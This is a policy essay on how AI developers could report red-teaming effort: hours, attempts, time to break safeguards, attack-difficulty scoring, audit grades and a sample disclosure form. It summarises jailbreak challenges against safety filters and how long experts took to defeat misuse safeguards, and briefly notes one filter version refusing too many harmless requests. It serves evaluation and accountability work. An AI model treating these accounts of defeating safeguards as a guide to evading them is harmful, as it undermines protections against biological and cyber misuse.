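Companies publish some counts of people and hours, such as OpenAI's total for the red-teaming of GPT-5, but a total doesn't show what the hours were for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that check a company's own tests from those that use the assessors' own methods and those that provide skills or staff the company lacks. An hour spent repeating a company's test can expose a mistake in it but is unlikely to reveal a danger the company never thought of. A company can also easily raise its total by inviting many beginners.

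Hours are more informative when the company also reports what the testers achieved. In early 2025 Anthropic published results from two attempts to break a new set of filters. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and found no universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic adjusted the filters and opened them to the public for a week. In the second attempt, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight challenges, one with a universal jailbreak.

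The rule of three applies to hours much as it does to runs. After 3,000 hours without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. One universal jailbreak in the next 3,700 hours is well within that bound, so the two results would be consistent even if the filters had stayed the same. The calculation makes the generous assumption that every hour is equally likely to produce a success.

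In January 2026 Anthropic reported attempts as well as hours for a newer version of the filters. Testers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. That averages one attempt every 31 seconds, so many were probably automated or slight variations on one another. Treating them all as independent runs would make the filters look safer than the evidence supports.

UK AISI reports how many hours its experts need to defeat a safeguard. For safeguards against biological misuse, this time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Unlike total red-teaming hours, which only show how long people tried, a longer time here means stronger protection. The six hours the institute needed with GPT-5.5 also measure time to defeat a safeguard, but for cyber misuse, so they aren't directly comparable with the biological misuse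 figure.

A company that reports how long attackers took to break its safeguards could make them look stronger by hiring less skilled attackers. The figure also leaves out earlier preparation, so a team that spent a year building tools against earlier models may be recorded as breaking a new one in an afternoon. The first attacker's time doesn't show how long later attackers will need, because once somebody publishes a working method, other people can copy it in minutes.

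### Grades and person-days in computer security

Governments that buy secure products often rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard under which approved laboratories test products such as smart cards and operating systems. At the lowest of its seven levels, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as its documents describe. At the highest, the developer has to support the design with mathematical proofs. The level depends on how much of the product the laboratory examines, how closely it looks at the design, and how formal its methods are, not on how many days it takes.

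A high level can mean little if the company has defined the threat narrowly. In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received level 4, about as high as ordinary commercial software goes. The certificate covered threats from a well-managed group of users who were not hostile and might make only casual attempts to break in. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. An AI company could similarly test its model rigorously, but only against attackers who give up after the first refusal. The American certification body has since stopped using the levels and now requires a specified set of tests for each type of product.

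The laboratories' manual also rates how hard an attack is by giving points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and special equipment. A product that can be defeated by an attack worth fewer than 10 points gets no rating for resistance. The table applies the published points to three invented attacks on an AI model, all with ordinary equipment and unlimited access.

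| Attack | Time | Expertise | Inside knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert needs six hours and only public information | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A beginner needs two months and only public information | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| An expert needs six hours and sensitive details from the developer | 0 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The points make time and skill roughly comparable, with an expert's day scoring almost as high as a beginner's two months. The committees behind the standard chose these values for smart cards and software, and nobody has shown that they suit AI models. Still, the last row shows why a report of how long a safeguard took to break needs to describe the testers' access. An attacker without the developer's internal details might have needed much longer than six hours, or failed.

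In 2026, researchers proposed similar grades for audits of AI companies. The four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of limited length, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Auditors at every level would need secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. Readers could use the grade to judge how far to trust the company's claims if its staff were careless or dishonest, which they can't judge from a number of days or hours. Someone would still have to check that an audit covered the risks that matter, or a company could earn a good grade from an audit that left them out, as Microsoft did with Windows 2000.

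Companies that hire penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission, normally buy person-days. The testing firm looks at the size of the system, quotes perhaps ten person-days at a daily rate, and stops when those days are used up. The client fixes the budget before anyone knows how many weaknesses there are. Ten person-days might be one tester for two weeks or five testers for two days, and the total, like a total of expert hours, doesn't show which. A firm can also pad the number by sending junior staff or by spending half of the days writing the report.

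AI companies could copy penetration testers' useful habit of reporting what limited their tests. The *Web Security Testing Guide*, a free manual from the security organisation OWASP, recommends that every report include a section on limitations, such as areas that were off limits, missing login details and lack of time. UK AISI similarly noted that it could not complete some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

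### The case for publishing results instead

All of these measures except the time to break a safeguard describe what went into the testing or the conditions for it, so a critic can fairly object that they don't measure the quality of the testing. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-5's system card that its standard test of forbidden requests had become so easy for its models that it "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety performance. A company could run that test many times and report every run honestly but still learn almost nothing.

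On this view, companies and testers should publish what they found, what they concluded and what could make the conclusion wrong. Canada's innovation department, ISED, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in what contexts the results hold. OpenAI has since adopted a similar standard for its own claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. The claim should come with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Outside assessors would then check whether the evidence supports it.

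Results are hard to compare between testers, though. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for testing the most capable models, so assessors design and analyse their studies differently. UK AISI hopes that agreed practices among government institutes will make their evaluations easier to compare.

Test reports also need to state effort when they include results. Readers don't need to know how long testers searched if they found a serious flaw, but finding nothing is much stronger evidence of safety after 2,000 hours than after 20. Effort therefore matters most in reports that found nothing, which are the ones companies most like to publish.

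Testers can sometimes estimate how many flaws they missed by comparing two separate searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a model and another finds 10, with six flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 20. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This estimate relies on all flaws being equally easy to find. In practice, flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other, so the true number left is probably higher. The method also requires that the teams work independently and that the model doesn't change during testing.

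### A one-page disclosure form

A company could report the most useful of these measures on a single page. The form below does this for the two companies in the earlier example, one with three people testing for 60 working days and the other with forty people testing for five, and adds further invented details. Both companies release the model two working days after testing ends.

| | Three people, 60 days | Forty people, five days |
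|---|---|---|
| Access period | 62 working days | 7 working days |
| Working period | 60 working days | 5 working days |
| Decision period | 61 working days | 6 working days |
| Expert hours | 1,440: biology 480, cybersecurity 480, elicitation 480 | 1,600: biology 400, cybersecurity 400, generalists 800 |
| Runs and token budget | 3,200 runs of up to 50 million tokens | 30,000 runs of up to 2 million tokens |
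| Versions tested | 16; the last is the released one | 2; the second is the released one |
| Expert hours on the released version | 24 | 640 |
| Scope | 3 risks | 10 risks |
| Access | Prompts and outputs, with and without safeguards | The same |
| Rounds of fixing and re-testing | 15 | 1 |
| Serious problems found and fixed | 15 found, 15 fixed | 48 found, 36 fixed |
| Results reused from an earlier model | Tests of the other 7 risks | None |
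| Left undone | New tests of 7 risks; a longer check of the last fix | 12 fixes; any study longer than five days |

The small team had fifteen rounds and the large team had one, but every fix produced a new version of the model, and the small team received the last version on day 60. That left it one day, or 24 expert hours, to test the version released to the public. The large team received its repaired version on the fourth day and spent 640 hours testing it. A reader who knew only that one model was tested for three months and the other for a week would not guess that the second was tested more in its final form.

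Counting runs gives a similar result. If the small team spread its runs evenly, it did 200 on each version, and finding no failures in the released one would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. Likewise, finding none in the large team's 15,000 runs on its second version would give a bound of 0.02%. However, the large team's runs were much shorter, so it may have missed abilities that appear only when a model can work for a long time.

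The form also shows what each company should do next. The first could freeze the model and spend another week testing the final version. The second should fix its 12 known problems, then check whether its 36 earlier fixes have caused new ones.

Companies already have most of this information, because they pay their testers and record their runs. They might object that some entries would help attackers or competitors, particularly the list of unfixed problems. They could have an outside party confirm those details, as STREAM allows, and publish only the number of problems.

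The last row is the easiest to abuse. A company that planned ten tests and finished six can describe the six as its plan and leave the row almost empty. To prevent this, the company could file a dated test plan with an outside party before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their trials. McCaslin and colleagues already ask companies to say whether they registered in advance what results would have changed their conclusions. Testers could still depart from the plan when they found something unexpected, as long as they recorded what they dropped to make time for it.
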